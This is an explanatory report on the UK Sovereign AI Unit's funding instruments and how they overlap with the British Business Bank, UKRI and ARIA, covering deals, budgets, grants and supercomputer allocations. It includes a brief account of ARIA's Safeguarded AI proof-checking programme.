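# The UK Sovereign AI Unit and its relations with the British Business Bank, UKRI and ARIA

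## What is the Sovereign AI Unit, and what do the other three funders do?

The Sovereign AI Unit is a UK government team that buys shares in British artificial intelligence companies. It also offers them research funding, help with visas and time on public supercomputers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up the unit in 2025. Its investment arm, the Sovereign AI Fund, opened on 16 April 2026 with up to £500 million. "Sovereign" refers to a country's ability to build or control technology that it would otherwise have to rent from abroad.

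Three older public bodies also fund British AI. The British Business Bank finances smaller and growing firms, mostly through private funds and lenders. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) contains the research councils, which fund academic research, and Innovate UK, which gives grants to businesses. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research. The government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in July 2026 and moved part of its work to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so any description of who oversees these bodies is accurate only as of its date.

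### From action plan to fund

The unit began as a recommendation in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government commissioned from the technology investor Matt Clifford soon after the 2024 election and published in January 2025. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) promised a "new function" to support "national champions at the frontier of AI". Its four examples of what the function might do were steering new computing capacity towards chosen companies, opening up datasets, helping talented people relocate to Britain, and introducing companies to the national security agencies. None involved buying shares. Ministers told Parliament on 13 January 2025 that the team would have the agility of the Vaccines Task Force, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

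Investment was part of the plan by June 2025. That month's Spending Review linked support for national AI champions to the British Business Bank, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, and the Industrial Strategy, published the same month, made digital technology one of eight priority sectors. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that DSIT had established the unit with up to £500 million, available from April 2026. The investment was then to go "via the British Business Bank" (Narayan, 2025, *Sovereign AI Unit*). The unit now invests through a separate government-owned company, British Technology Investments, instead.

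James Wise, a venture capitalist at Balderton Capital, became the unit's chair in November 2025. *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs, Growth* (Narayan, 2025), a letter to a House of Lords committee, described the unit as a future "go-to fund" for start-ups and scale-ups (fast-growing firms past the start-up stage).

Before the fund opened, the unit's work looked more like research funding than venture capital. It gave £8 million to OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery, and supercomputer time to a University of Cambridge project on modelling materials, according to the UK government's one-year progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). It also expanded the Encode fellowship, a scheme run by ARIA and the investment firm Pillar VC that places talented researchers in AI for science. Leong (2025), a government whip in the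 Lords, put the unit's contribution to Encode at £5 million in a letter dated January 2025, evidently a mistake for 2026.

The launch took place on 16 April 2026 at the self-driving company Wayve. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* names the fund's first equity investment as Callosum, a London company whose software makes different kinds of chip work together. Six other start-ups received supercomputer time. The unit obtained a right of first refusal on future investment in some of them, so public computing time can lead to a public shareholding.

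### What a company can get

The unit invests between £1 million and £10 million at a time. Sovereign AI's *Our mission*, a web page from launch week, advertised investments "between £1m and £20m". A month later, Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) set out a strategy of early-stage investments of up to £10 million alongside private investors, and the unit's home page still gave £10 million in early December 2026. The unit has probably dropped the £20 million figure, though it gave no reason for the change on any of the three pages.

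The size of the fund is less certain. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, the government promised an additional £60 million, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), published in City AM on Budget day, gave the same figure. But the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), a press release of 23 November, put the Budget's addition at £140 million. By December Sovereign AI was advertising a fund of "£600M+". That fits an addition of £140 million to the original £500 million, whereas adding £60 million would bring the total to only £560 million. This favours the Cabinet Office's figure but doesn't explain where the other £80 million came from.

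Computing time may matter as much as cash to a company that trains its own models. Each start-up can apply for up to 1 million GPU hours on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the country's network of publicly funded AI supercomputers. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation, so the maximum equals 1,000 chips running non-stop for about six weeks. Applicants don't need to have sold shares to the unit. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* listed four tests: strategic relevance to the UK, a path to growth, technical quality, and a real need for that much computing. The unit had closed the application round by September 2026.

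Companies the fund invests in get visa decisions within one working day and an initial ten free visas for research staff. The unit later added a scheme that refunds visa fees and the immigration health surcharge, and opened it to companies that receive only computing time or research money. The research money, called Strategic Assets, pays for things that many start-ups could use, such as datasets and automated laboratories, in awards of up to £10 million. The government can also buy from start-ups. At the end of August 2026, HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) invited them to compete for contracts that let suppliers keep their intellectual property. The first four challenges concern NHS productivity, defence, more efficient computing and the safe use of AI agents.

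In its May strategy, the unit named five priority areas: medical research, efficient computing, AI for science, new kinds of model, and AI governance and safety. The October Budget added a sixth, physical and industrial AI, which covers robots, autonomous systems and models for factories and energy networks.

Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, but they do not pick the companies. An investment committee under the fund's managing partner makes those decisions, up to a set limit, with authority from the board of British Technology Investments, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*. The managing partner is a civil servant, and ministers had no say in the appointment. Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, told Parliament that the government would judge the fund by whether it grows important AI companies and anchors them in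 the UK, draws in private capital and strengthens the wider industry. Financial return does not head that list, though Wise, quoted in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), has made the prospect of "huge commercial success" a criterion for investing.

### Equity, grants and funds of funds

The four bodies differ most in the type of funding they provide. An equity investment buys a share of a company. A grant pays for a piece of work without buying a share. A fund of funds puts money into private investment funds, whose managers choose which companies to back.

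For example, if the unit invests £5 million in a start-up in return for equity, and both sides agree that the company was worth £20 million before the investment, it is worth £25 million afterwards and the unit owns a fifth. If a buyer later pays £100 million for the company, the unit receives £20 million, or less if other investors have diluted its stake. If the company fails, the unit loses its £5 million.

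Suppose Innovate UK gives the same company a £5 million grant instead. The founders give up no shares, so when the company is sold for £100 million, the state receives only tax. This makes grants expensive for the taxpayer when a company succeeds, but they suit work that is too uncertain, or too far from a product, for any investor to value.

The British Business Bank might instead supply £20 million of an £80 million private fund. The fund's managers buy the same fifth of the start-up for £5 million, of which £1.25 million is in effect the bank's. When the company sells for £100 million, the bank's quarter of the fund's proceeds is £5 million, before the managers take their fees and share of the profit. The bank's money has grown fourfold, as the unit's did, but private investors supplied three quarters of the investment and the managers chose the company.

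### The three older funders

**The British Business Bank** is a state-owned company. In a written answer on AI and growth on 28 April 2026, Baroness Lloyd gave its size, on behalf of the government, as £25.6 billion (Lloyd (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*). That figure is the bank's total financial capacity for loans and equity in every sector, so its annual investment is a better comparison with the Sovereign AI Fund. BusinessCloud reported that the increased capacity would let the bank invest around £2.5 billion a year, a rise of two thirds. The whole Sovereign AI Fund, even at £640 million, is about a quarter of that annual amount.

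Much of the bank's equity money goes through funds of funds. National Technology News' *British Business Bank invests £50m in AI startup fund* describes a £50 million investment in a fund run by the London firm SuperSeed, which will choose start-ups that apply AI in manufacturing, energy and construction. The bank also buys stakes directly in companies chosen by its own investment staff; in November 2026 it and the unit both backed the chip designer Fractile. The bank is shifting its emphasis towards larger companies. At the 2025 Budget the UK government said that 60% of the bank's venture and growth investment would go to scale-ups, and Lewis Silkin's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) also reports a plan for at least five new funds for Series B rounds, usually a company's third round or so of outside investment.

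**UKRI** is an executive non-departmental public body (DSIT, 2026), which means it spends public money under a department's oversight but makes its own day-to-day decisions. It has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, its largest single area of investment, according to an announcement on the political archive UKPOL. That averages £400 million a year. The figure excludes AI work within UKRI's other programmes but includes projects that UKRI carries out on DSIT's behalf, so UKRI did not choose all of the spending freely.

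UKRI gives out most of its money as grants. The research councils fund researchers, chiefly in universities, and have other experts in the field judge the proposals. Innovate UK runs competitions for businesses, and independent assessors score the entries. One typical scheme, its new £130 million Growth Catalyst, offers companies grants with tailored support. Supporting business is a large part of UKRI's work. Under its 2025 Budget plans, the government would channel £7 billion through UKRI to innovative firms across all industries.

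**ARIA** has the same legal classification as UKRI but chooses what to fund very differently. Parliament created it by statute in 2022 to fund research that might fail but would matter greatly if it worked. It hires scientists and engineers as programme directors. Each director defines a problem, designs a programme around it and decides whom to fund, with far less committee review than a research council would require. The money can go to universities, companies or non-profit groups. One programme, Safeguarded AI, seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. The 2025 Spending Review gave ARIA at least £1 billion. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* notes that Clifford was ARIA's chair when he wrote the Action Plan, in which the unit has its origins.

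| | Sovereign AI Unit | British Business Bank | UKRI | ARIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Government team; invests through a state-owned company | State-owned company | Executive non-departmental public body | Executive non-departmental public body |
| Money | £500m at launch; "£600M+" by December 2026 | £25.6bn total capacity; around £2.5bn of investment a year | £1.6bn directly for AI, 2026 to 2030 | At least £1bn from the 2025 Spending Review |
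| Main instrument | Equity of £1m to £10m, plus computing time | Funds of funds and lending; some direct equity | Grants | Research funding through programmes |
| Typical recipient | Early-stage AI company | Private fund or lender, and through it a smaller firm | University researcher; business with a development project | Research team in a university, company or non-profit |
| Who chooses | Investment committee | Private fund managers; bank staff for direct deals | Expert reviewers and assessors | Programme director |

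The sums in the table cover different periods and purposes. Only the unit's and UKRI's figures are for AI alone. UKRI's figure covers a stated number of years, but the unit's has no published end date.

### The government's account of who does what

The day before the launch, Narayan replied to questions from the Labour MP Chi Onwurah about Britain's dependence on foreign technology. Narayan (2026) wrote that the new fund would invest in early-stage AI companies, while partners elsewhere in government would act "earlier" or "later". The examples were ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, which works on hardware for running trained models, for "earlier", and the British Business Bank's support for AI scale-ups for "later". That week, Wise told Tech.eu that founders who need larger investments than the unit makes would have a "hotline" to the bank.

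If Narayan's account is right, a typical company should get funding from ARIA first, the unit next and the bank last, and two of them should seldom fund the same round. The account leaves out UKRI, which is a large omission because UKRI has committed more to AI than the unit has in total. UKRI pays for university research, which is surely "earlier", and also for product development in companies that the unit might want to back. The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) lists UKRI beside the British Business Bank as a body the unit works with. The boundary with the bank is also less clear than the letter implies, since the unit now describes its range as "Pre-Seed to Growth", and the bank is supposed to take over at growth.

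## How do the unit and the British Business Bank divide investment in AI companies?

The unit and the British Business Bank sometimes buy shares in the same company at the same time, although ministers describe one as investing earlier than the other.

### From the bank to a separate company

In June 2025 the government gave the bank £4 billion to invest in the eight Industrial Strategy sectors. Scottish Business News reported that one planned use was "early-stage direct investments into UK AI companies", to keep promising ones in the country. The Sovereign AI Fund does roughly the same job today. Narayan's answer to Parliament in September, that the bank would supply the unit's investment, was consistent with the plan for direct investments.

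When the two bodies first backed the same company, in April 2026, the unit was already investing its own money on top of the bank's. In a May answer recorded on Parallel Parliament, Narayan confirmed that the unit's equity investments would go through British Technology Investments (BTI), a company that DSIT already owned. Narayan gave no reason for the change and did not mention the bank. The most likely reason is that using BTI gave the unit more control. If the bank had held the money, its staff would presumably have had to approve every deal, whereas BTI let the unit's team decide on equity investments as well as computing time. Ministers may also have wanted an investor willing to take more risk than the bank.

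Under the system Narayan described in May 2026, the managing partner chairs the fund's investment committee, which picks companies within limits set by ministers and the BTI board. Each month the committee reports its decisions and the performance of its investments to the BTI board. It also reports to the Sovereign AI Strategy Board, which oversees the whole programme. Ministers answer to Parliament for the fund.

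The BTI board can decide exceptional cases itself. Narayan did not give the committee's limit or the criteria for an exceptional case. Narayan's description predates the abolition of DSIT in July. The Cabinet Office has led the announcements of the unit's deals since August.

Narayan gave part of this account in reply to a question about conflicts of interest involving Suzanne Ashman, who worked in venture capital before she was appointed to lead the fund. In a separate answer on Parallel Parliament, Narayan said that the managing partner takes no part in decisions involving personal or financial interests. Neither answer included a similar rule for the unit's chair, James Wise, though neither said he had a role in individual deals. His firm, Balderton, has since invested in the chip designer Fractile in the same funding round as the unit, so it matters how far he is removed from such decisions.

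### Funds, direct stakes and cheque sizes

The law firm Travers Smith's briefing *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* says that the bank invests through funds while the unit picks companies, which is true of most of the bank's venture capital. On 15 October 2026, Tech.eu's *British Business Bank invests £180M across AI and deeptech funds* reported investments in six funds, an average of £30 million each. National Technology News noted that the bank's £50 million for SuperSeed came from a programme that aims to get more equity funding to early-stage companies. The bank therefore already reaches companies as young as those the unit wants, through private fund managers.

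The British Business Bank also invests directly in companies, on a much larger scale than the unit. In summer 2026 it said that it expected to put around £2 billion a year into British venture capital, including about £400 million directly into companies. At that rate, its direct investment team would invest the equivalent of the Sovereign AI Fund's original £500 million in 15 months, although the team covers life sciences and other technologies as well as AI. By summer 2026 the team had invested more than £600 million in over 50 companies, more than half of that money in the previous nine months.

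The unit and the British Business Bank appear to divide investments by size, with the boundary at £10 million. The unit invests up to that amount. The bank's first investment in a company is typically £10 million to £40 million, and its total investment may reach £75 million over the years.

The bank's actual deals fit this division less neatly. The table shows four direct investments from 2026, with shares of each round calculated at an exchange rate of about 75p to the dollar.

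| Company | Funding round | Bank's investment | Bank's share of the round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wayve, self-driving software | $1.2bn Series D | £25m | about 3% |
| Ineffable Intelligence, AI research | $1.1bn seed | $20m | about 2% |
| Oxford Quantum Circuits, quantum computers | £260m Series C | £100m | 38% |
| Salience Labs, photonic chips | $125m Series B | £10m | about 11% |

The British Business Bank has used both of its methods to invest in Wayve. It first held a share through a Balderton fund that it backed in 2019, and bought its own stake seven years later. It argued that British institutions were too often missing from late funding rounds, and said it wanted to draw them in and give taxpayers a share of the gains. Some pension money followed. According to the bank's *Three UK pension funds invest into UK venture capital*, £8 million of the £25 million came from a new fund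 that it runs for pension savers.

The British Business Bank put £7 million into the Series A round of Oxford Quantum Circuits, which is not mainly an AI company, in 2022. It committed another £100 million in June 2026, well above the £75 million it describes as its usual maximum for one company. A smaller example is the £10 million investment in Salience Labs, a chip company that appears in the bank's *The latest news and press releases* for October. The unit could have made that investment under its own rules.

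### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion in a seed round, normally a start-up's first substantial investment. The British Business Bank called it the largest seed round in European history. The private investors included Sequoia, Nvidia and Google.

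The bank says it invested $20 million in Ineffable Intelligence through a subsidiary, British Patient Capital, which *UK's Ineffable Intelligence raises largest European seed round in history* (Symcox, 2026) reports as £15 million. The unit's amount is undisclosed. In the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, DSIT confirmed only that the unit's money was additional to the bank's. It declined to give figures for individual deals because they are commercially sensitive.

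If the unit invested £10 million, the top of its range, it would have supplied 1.2% of the round of about £825 million, and the two public investors together would have supplied about 3%. If it invested £20 million, the maximum it advertised at launch, the combined share would have been a little over 4%, and private investors would still have provided nearly all the money.

The bank's participation in Ineffable's seed round is hard to square with Narayan's letter of 15 April, less than two weeks earlier, which had described the bank as investing "later" than the unit. Seed rounds are usually the earliest stage of venture investment. But Ineffable's was almost as large as Wayve's Series D, so the deal would fall to the bank if the two bodies divided investments by size. The names of funding rounds have become a poor guide to how much money an AI company needs.

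### Fractile

Fractile, based in London and Bristol, designs chips for inference, the stage at which a trained AI model produces its answers. It announced a Series C funding round on 11 November 2026. *UK-backed AI chip startup Fractile hits $7 billion valuation in funding round* (Tabahriti, 2026) gives the amount as $720 million. Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint led the round, and the unit and the bank were among the other investors. *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (Cabinet Office, 2026) values the round at over £500 million and the company at over £5 billion, but does not give the size of either public stake.

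At that day's exchange rate, the round came to about £539 million and the valuation to £5.2 billion. The table shows the stake that investments of different sizes would have bought.

| Possible investment | Share of the round | Share of the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £10m, the unit's usual maximum | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| £20m, the maximum advertised at launch | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| £50m, the unit's £10m plus £40m from the bank | 9.3% | just under 1% |

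Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*, citing The Telegraph shortly before the announcement, put the government's share far higher, at "hundreds of millions of pounds". Even £200 million would have been 37% of the round and 40% of the fund's original budget. An investor contributing that much would normally be named among the round's leaders, but the unit was not. The report probably mistook the total raised for the unit's contribution, though this can't be confirmed unless the unit's figure is published.

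This time the unit looks out of place, because Fractile is one of Britain's most valuable technology start-ups. The bank's investment fits its own strategy. Its chief investment officer, Leandros Kalisperas, told an accountancy magazine that Britain's shortage of capital is in "later-stage rounds of Series C and above" (ICAEW's *A busier business bank*), and Fractile's round is one of these.

Fractile can be called "early" because it plans to launch its first commercial chip only in 2027, even if investors value it like a mature business. The same is true of OLIX, another designer of inference chips, which became the unit's fifth equity investment in the summer. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) describes OLIX as worth more than $1 billion two years after its founding, and still calls the unit a backer of "early-stage" companies. If "early"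 refers to the product, the unit is keeping to its brief, but Fractile and Ineffable are too early for the bank. Neither a definition based on product nor one based on valuation fits both investors' remits in both deals.

### What does a second public investor add?

The unit adds very little money. In evidence to MPs published by UK Parliament, the bank said it had previously been able to put £15 million into a £50 million round. With its new capital, it could put £50 million or £60 million into a round of about £200 million, which it called "genuine scale-up capital". In both examples the bank would supply at least a quarter of the round. It supplied more than a quarter at Oxford Quantum Circuits, but at Ineffable the bank and the unit together supplied well under a quarter. At Fractile the bank would have needed to invest £135 million to reach that share.

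A small stake can still be a good investment. If Fractile's shares triple in value, a £10 million stake becomes worth £30 million. But the government wants to keep these companies British, and an owner of 0.2% cannot stop a sale or a move abroad by voting its shares. The fund does not require companies to stay in the UK, as Travers Smith points out, but relies on making them want to stay.

The case for including the unit in these deals therefore depends on what it offers besides cash. Sovereign AI (2026) listed supercomputer access, visas and "the unique levers of the British state" as its support for Ineffable. The bank can't offer any of these. However, a start-up can get computing time from the unit without selling it any shares, so this support doesn't explain why the unit also needed a stake. A better argument for the stake is that taxpayers should share in the gains if public help makes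 a company more valuable.

Government contracts may matter more than investment from either the unit or the bank, because a chip company with no product on the market needs customers at least as much as it needs another shareholder. In early December 2026 the Business Secretary announced contracts worth more than £140 million for OLIX, Fractile and a third hardware company, Lumai, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months* (2026). That averages almost £47 million each, several times the unit's largest usual investment.

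The bank can keep investing in a company when the unit's money runs out. An early shareholder's percentage shrinks if it buys nothing in later rounds, and a fund limited to £10 million at a time cannot buy enough to maintain its percentage in companies that raise hundreds of millions. The two bodies therefore have a reason to invest together from the start, so that the bank gets to know the company before the company needs a larger sum. Ministers have not described joint investment as their policy, and it differs from a handover in which the unit invests "earlier" and the bank "later".

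Joint deals also create extra work, because two public teams must assess the same company. The unit and the bank shared at least some of the work on Ineffable, where the law firm Ashurst advised both.

### Companies that outgrow the fund

In the House of Lords on 1 June 2026, a peer welcomed the fund's help for start-ups but said the "tragedy" was losing British AI companies to foreign investors and overseas platforms once they were ready to scale. The peer asked what the fund or the government would do to keep these companies headquartered in Britain.

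The minister agreed with the diagnosis and replied that Britain should be the best place "to start, to scale and to stay". That depended on more than the fund, the minister said, citing public computing power, government procurement and AI growth zones, which are areas set aside for data centres. The minister also pointed to foreign investment coming into the country, although the concern was about foreign ownership. The reply did not mention the British Business Bank, which Narayan's letter in April had presented as the source of support for AI companies that need to scale. The UK government (2025) had made helping promising companies "scale and stay here" a priority in the bank's new mandate, which took effect that month.

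The October Budget gave the fund extra money to help companies "scale and succeed here". HM Treasury puts the amount at £60 million, and the Cabinet Office puts it at £140 million. The smaller sum would pay for six investments of £10 million and equals about a ninth of Fractile's round. The larger would pay for 14 and equals about a quarter. Either sum allows the unit to back more companies, but doesn't help it follow a company into the rounds that worried the Lords, because investments are still limited to £10 million.

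Travers Smith had made a similar criticism soon after the launch. It argued that Britain was not short of seed funding and that the fund "does not obviously fix" the shortage at the growth stage. It compared the fund with the European Union's planned Scaleup Europe Fund, which is to have €5 billion and make investments of at least €100 million, large enough to lead a round. Among British public investors in technology companies, the bank has come closest to that with its £100 million for Oxford Quantum Circuits, but it has announced nothing of that size for an AI company.

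## Where does the unit's research support meet that of UKRI and ARIA?

The unit funds research as well as buying shares, so its work overlaps with that of UKRI and ARIA. In a February 2026 post quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government’s £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026), the unit's chair, James Wise, wrote that it was "not a grant-making institution" and that Innovate UK, ARIA and others already ran well-funded research programmes. Two months later, however, the unit opened with its Strategic Assets grants, part of what the UK government described as a £282 million offer to support start-ups with research and development.

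### Is the £282 million part of the £500 million?

The unit's research offer is probably funded from its Spending Review allocation, although the launch announcement left this open. Lloyd (2026), in *New Businesses*, told Parliament that the Spending Review had allocated up to £500 million to the unit for "targeted support" to companies. That allocation was for the whole unit, not only for its equity investments. However, Sovereign AI says that the grants programme "sits alongside our fund", which could mean a separate budget.

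Whether the unit is mainly a research funder or mainly an investor depends on whether the £282 million for research support is part of its £500 million. If it is, research support takes 56% of the original budget and leaves £218 million for buying shares, enough for 21 investments of £10 million. If it is separate, the unit had £782 million at launch, and ministers would surely have publicised that figure.

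Two schemes, together worth up to £260 million, appear to make up most of the offer. Sovereign AI (2026) expected spending on Strategic Assets to reach up to £160 million over four years, subject to approval. The competition for government contracts is now worth up to £100 million. In April, the contracts were valued at £80 million in a notice copied in Stotles' *Request for Information*. The unit's earlier spending on OpenBind and the Encode fellowship, £13 million in all, may account for some of the rest.

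### Grants for things that companies share

The first round of Strategic Assets had £9 million for grants of £1 million to £9 million, so one grant could have used the whole budget. Companies, universities and charities could apply to build a dataset or an automated laboratory. A grant can cover all of a project's eligible costs if the results are openly available and the creator makes no commercial use of them. If the creator will profit from the project, the grant normally covers up to half of those costs, or up to 70% if the project could not go ahead with less and gives other users broad access.

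The law firm CMS's *From strategy to spend* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile this with Wise's statement. A good dataset lowers costs for every company that uses it, so private investors have little reason to pay its full cost when most of the benefit goes to companies they don't own. A venture fund that expects to own shares in many AI start-ups has more reason to pay, because several of its companies might use the same dataset.

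That reasoning works well for open datasets but less well for the commercial projects, where the unit helps a company build a product to sell, much as Innovate UK does. The unit has therefore become a grant-maker, though a specialised one.

The unit chooses projects differently from a research council. Applicants first send a short expression of interest, which officials aim to assess within three working days. Those invited to continue submit a full application, which must score at least four out of five for each of feasibility, impact, governance and value for money. An investment committee then judges how well the project fits the unit's strategy and makes the final decision. A university team that wants to build a dataset for biologists would therefore have to persuade investors rather than the other biologists a research council would consult.

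### UKRI's larger budget

UKRI has £38.6 billion to spend over four years, including £9.2 billion in 2026–27, according to DSIT (2026). It has set aside £1.6 billion of the total, about 4%, directly for AI. That averages £400 million a year, nearly twice ARIA's whole budget of £220 million for 2026–27.

The government sorts UKRI's spending by purpose. Kendall (2025), a letter from the then technology secretary to a committee of MPs, gave these amounts:

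- over £14 billion for research that scientists propose out of curiosity;
- £8 billion for government priorities, through projects meant to attract private money in the short to medium term;
- £7 billion for starting and growing innovative companies.

The remaining £9.6 billion or so pays for the skills and infrastructure that all of this work needs. The unit has little to do with curiosity-driven research. Its grants for datasets and laboratories would fit easily under government priorities, and its help for start-ups would fit under innovative companies.

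Kendall also argued for grants, saying that in the six years after a business receives its first research grant, its employment grows by 21% and its turnover by 23% relative to similar firms without one. Wise had argued for equity on the grounds that the taxpayer should be rewarded for taking a risk, but if these figures are right, grants also reward the taxpayer, through higher tax receipts, without the taxpayer owning any shares. The comparison may overstate the effect of grants, since assessors try to pick the more promising firms and some of those would have grown faster anyway.

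Innovate UK was already funding "sovereign AI" before the unit's fund opened. Its 2025 competition, *Sovereign AI*, offered businesses a share of £1.6 million to show that a new AI technology could work in principle. Projects lasted one to three months and had to finish by 31 March 2026, about two weeks before the unit's launch. The competition's themes resembled the unit's: new kinds of model, chip design, materials, health, defence, and systems that are "safe by design".

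| | Unit: Strategic Assets, first round | Innovate UK: Sovereign AI proof of concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total available | £9m | At least £1.6m |
| Size | Grants of £1m to £9m | Projects costing £50,000 to £120,000 |
| Share of a company's costs | Normally up to 50%, exceptionally 70% | Up to 70% for small firms, 60% for medium, 50% for large |
| Who can lead | Companies, universities, charities and other UK bodies | UK businesses |
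| What it pays for | Datasets and automated laboratories for others to use | A first demonstration of the company's own technology |

The grants are so different in size that few applicants would have had to choose between them. A small firm could receive at most £84,000 from Innovate UK, a twelfth of the unit's smallest grant. The competition could have prepared companies to apply to the unit. Applicants had to say how much computing power and training data they would need if the project succeeded, and the unit offers help with both. But a company that finished its project in March still had to apply to the unit from scratch.

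The overlap is closer in datasets. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* competition, now closed, offered organisations a share of £4.5 million to create datasets and benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. It was half the size of the unit's first round and had a very similar purpose. The case for running both is that the unit can fund a laboratory or a dataset too expensive for an ordinary Innovate UK project. Separate competitions for datasets of the same size would be harder to justify.

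OpenBind is an example of how the unit adds to what UKRI already supports. To design a drug, chemists look for a molecule that attaches to a particular protein in the body. AI models can predict which molecules will do so, but they must be trained on many measured examples. OpenBind produces those examples at Diamond Light Source, a national facility in Oxfordshire whose intense X-rays reveal how molecules and proteins fit together. UKRI is Diamond's main funder, through one of its research councils. The unit's £8 million pays for data from a machine that another public body had already built, and drug-discovery start-ups can use the results.

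### Who gets time on the supercomputers?

More than one public body allocates time on the AIRR supercomputers, which both companies and academics want to use. AIRR consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, according to a DSIT procurement notice. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing built and runs Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million and supplies the unit's computing time, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The centre does not decide which start-ups may use the machine.

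The unit makes that decision for companies in its own programme. It chose the first six through an open competition in spring 2026, and at the time was in talks with around 30 more. Academics mostly apply through competitions that UKRI runs. Before its fund opened, the unit also gave AIRR time to research projects, Narayan told Parliament in September 2025.

The start-ups' allocations are large enough to matter to researchers. Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, which could supply about 48 million GPU hours a year if they ran continuously. One start-up with the maximum of 1 million hours would use about 2% of that. Six would use an eighth, and 30 more would use over 60%. Most companies may receive less than the maximum, but any hours they get are unavailable to university teams on the same machine.

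The government plans to respond by expanding the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, partly by renting cloud computing from private suppliers. Kendall said it had earmarked £250 million for free computing time for British researchers and start-ups. DSIT's budget for 2026–27 put the AIRR expansion and the unit in the same part of the department, and they were the main reasons for a planned £150.3 million rise in that part's capital spending. Competition for computing hours should ease if the expansion arrives on time.

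The unit can also offer investment alongside computing time. In November 2026 it gave both to Potential Sciences, a start-up that uses AI to design medicines, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). UKRI can offer a researcher a grant and AIRR time, but would not normally take a share in their company.

### Safeguarded AI and the unit's interest in safety

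ARIA and the unit both want AI systems that people can trust, but they fund very different work. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aims to supplement testing with proof, which covers a system's behaviour in every case that a mathematical description allows, not just the cases that someone tried.

The method begins with a formal model of the world, which precisely describes whatever the AI system will act on, including what is uncertain about it. People then write a safety specification, which sets out what must never happen. The AI system proposes an action, together with a proof that the action obeys the specification in every situation the model allows. A separate program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails, so nobody has to trust the AI system itself.

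Suppose an AI system decides when to recharge a hospital's backup battery, which holds 50 units of energy. According to the model, the hospital uses between 5 and 8 units an hour. The specification requires at least 10 units to remain at all times. If the system proposes to recharge after five hours, the hospital will have used at most 40 units, so the checker accepts the plan. If it proposes to wait six hours, the hospital might use 48 and leave only 2. The checker rejects that plan, even though it would work on most days.

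The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the hospital starts using 9 units an hour, the approved plan leaves 5 units and breaks the rule, even though the proof contained no mistake. Engineers can describe a battery or an electricity grid fairly accurately, but writing equations for a chatbot that gives medical advice is much harder, as is defining "harm" precisely enough for a program to check. The approach therefore looks most promising for machines with a narrow job.

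ARIA gave the programme £59 million. David Dalrymple led it as programme director, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director in 2024. The original plan included £18 million for a new organisation to develop the AI component. In 2025 ARIA reportedly dropped that part because general-purpose models were improving quickly, and concentrated on the mathematical tools for writing models and checking proofs.

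The unit's priority area for "Trust, Safety & Assurance" is about companies. Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* argues that Britain can "define the conditions under which models are trusted" without building every model itself. A start-up that sold testing or monitoring software to banks and hospitals would fit. So would one that turned Safeguarded AI's tools into a product, so that programme could be a source of companies for the unit.

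Ministers have not emphasised that possibility. When a peer asked what the government was doing for start-ups in AI safety, Lloyd named the unit, a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, and a scheme for trying out AI products under supervision. Lloyd did not mention ARIA, although its Safeguarded AI programme would have been an obvious example.

The unit's spending on safety is more practical. One challenge in its £100 million competition, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is to find a way to judge the risks of letting a particular AI agent work in a particular organisation. The winners need to produce something security managers can use soon, and the challenge does not require mathematical proof.

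UKRI and ARIA have a more direct connection in safety research. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. UKRI and ARIA were both among the backers it announced in July 2025. This does not show how much either contributed, but the two had a common programme for open research in this field before the unit made its first equity investment.

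### AI hardware

The unit and ARIA overlap most clearly in computer hardware. Callosum became the unit's first equity investment in April 2026. Earlier that year, it had raised $10.25 million in a round led by the investment firm Plural "with support from ARIA" (Kaura, 2026, *Sovereign AI Unit opens for business*). Fractile had also received ARIA funding before the unit backed it.

Both cases fit Narayan's description of ARIA as acting "earlier" than the unit, though at Callosum the gap was a few months at most. The unit could add supercomputer time, a public customer and a little more capital. It did not have to support an idea that private investors had ignored, because a venture capital firm was already backing Callosum when ARIA supported it.

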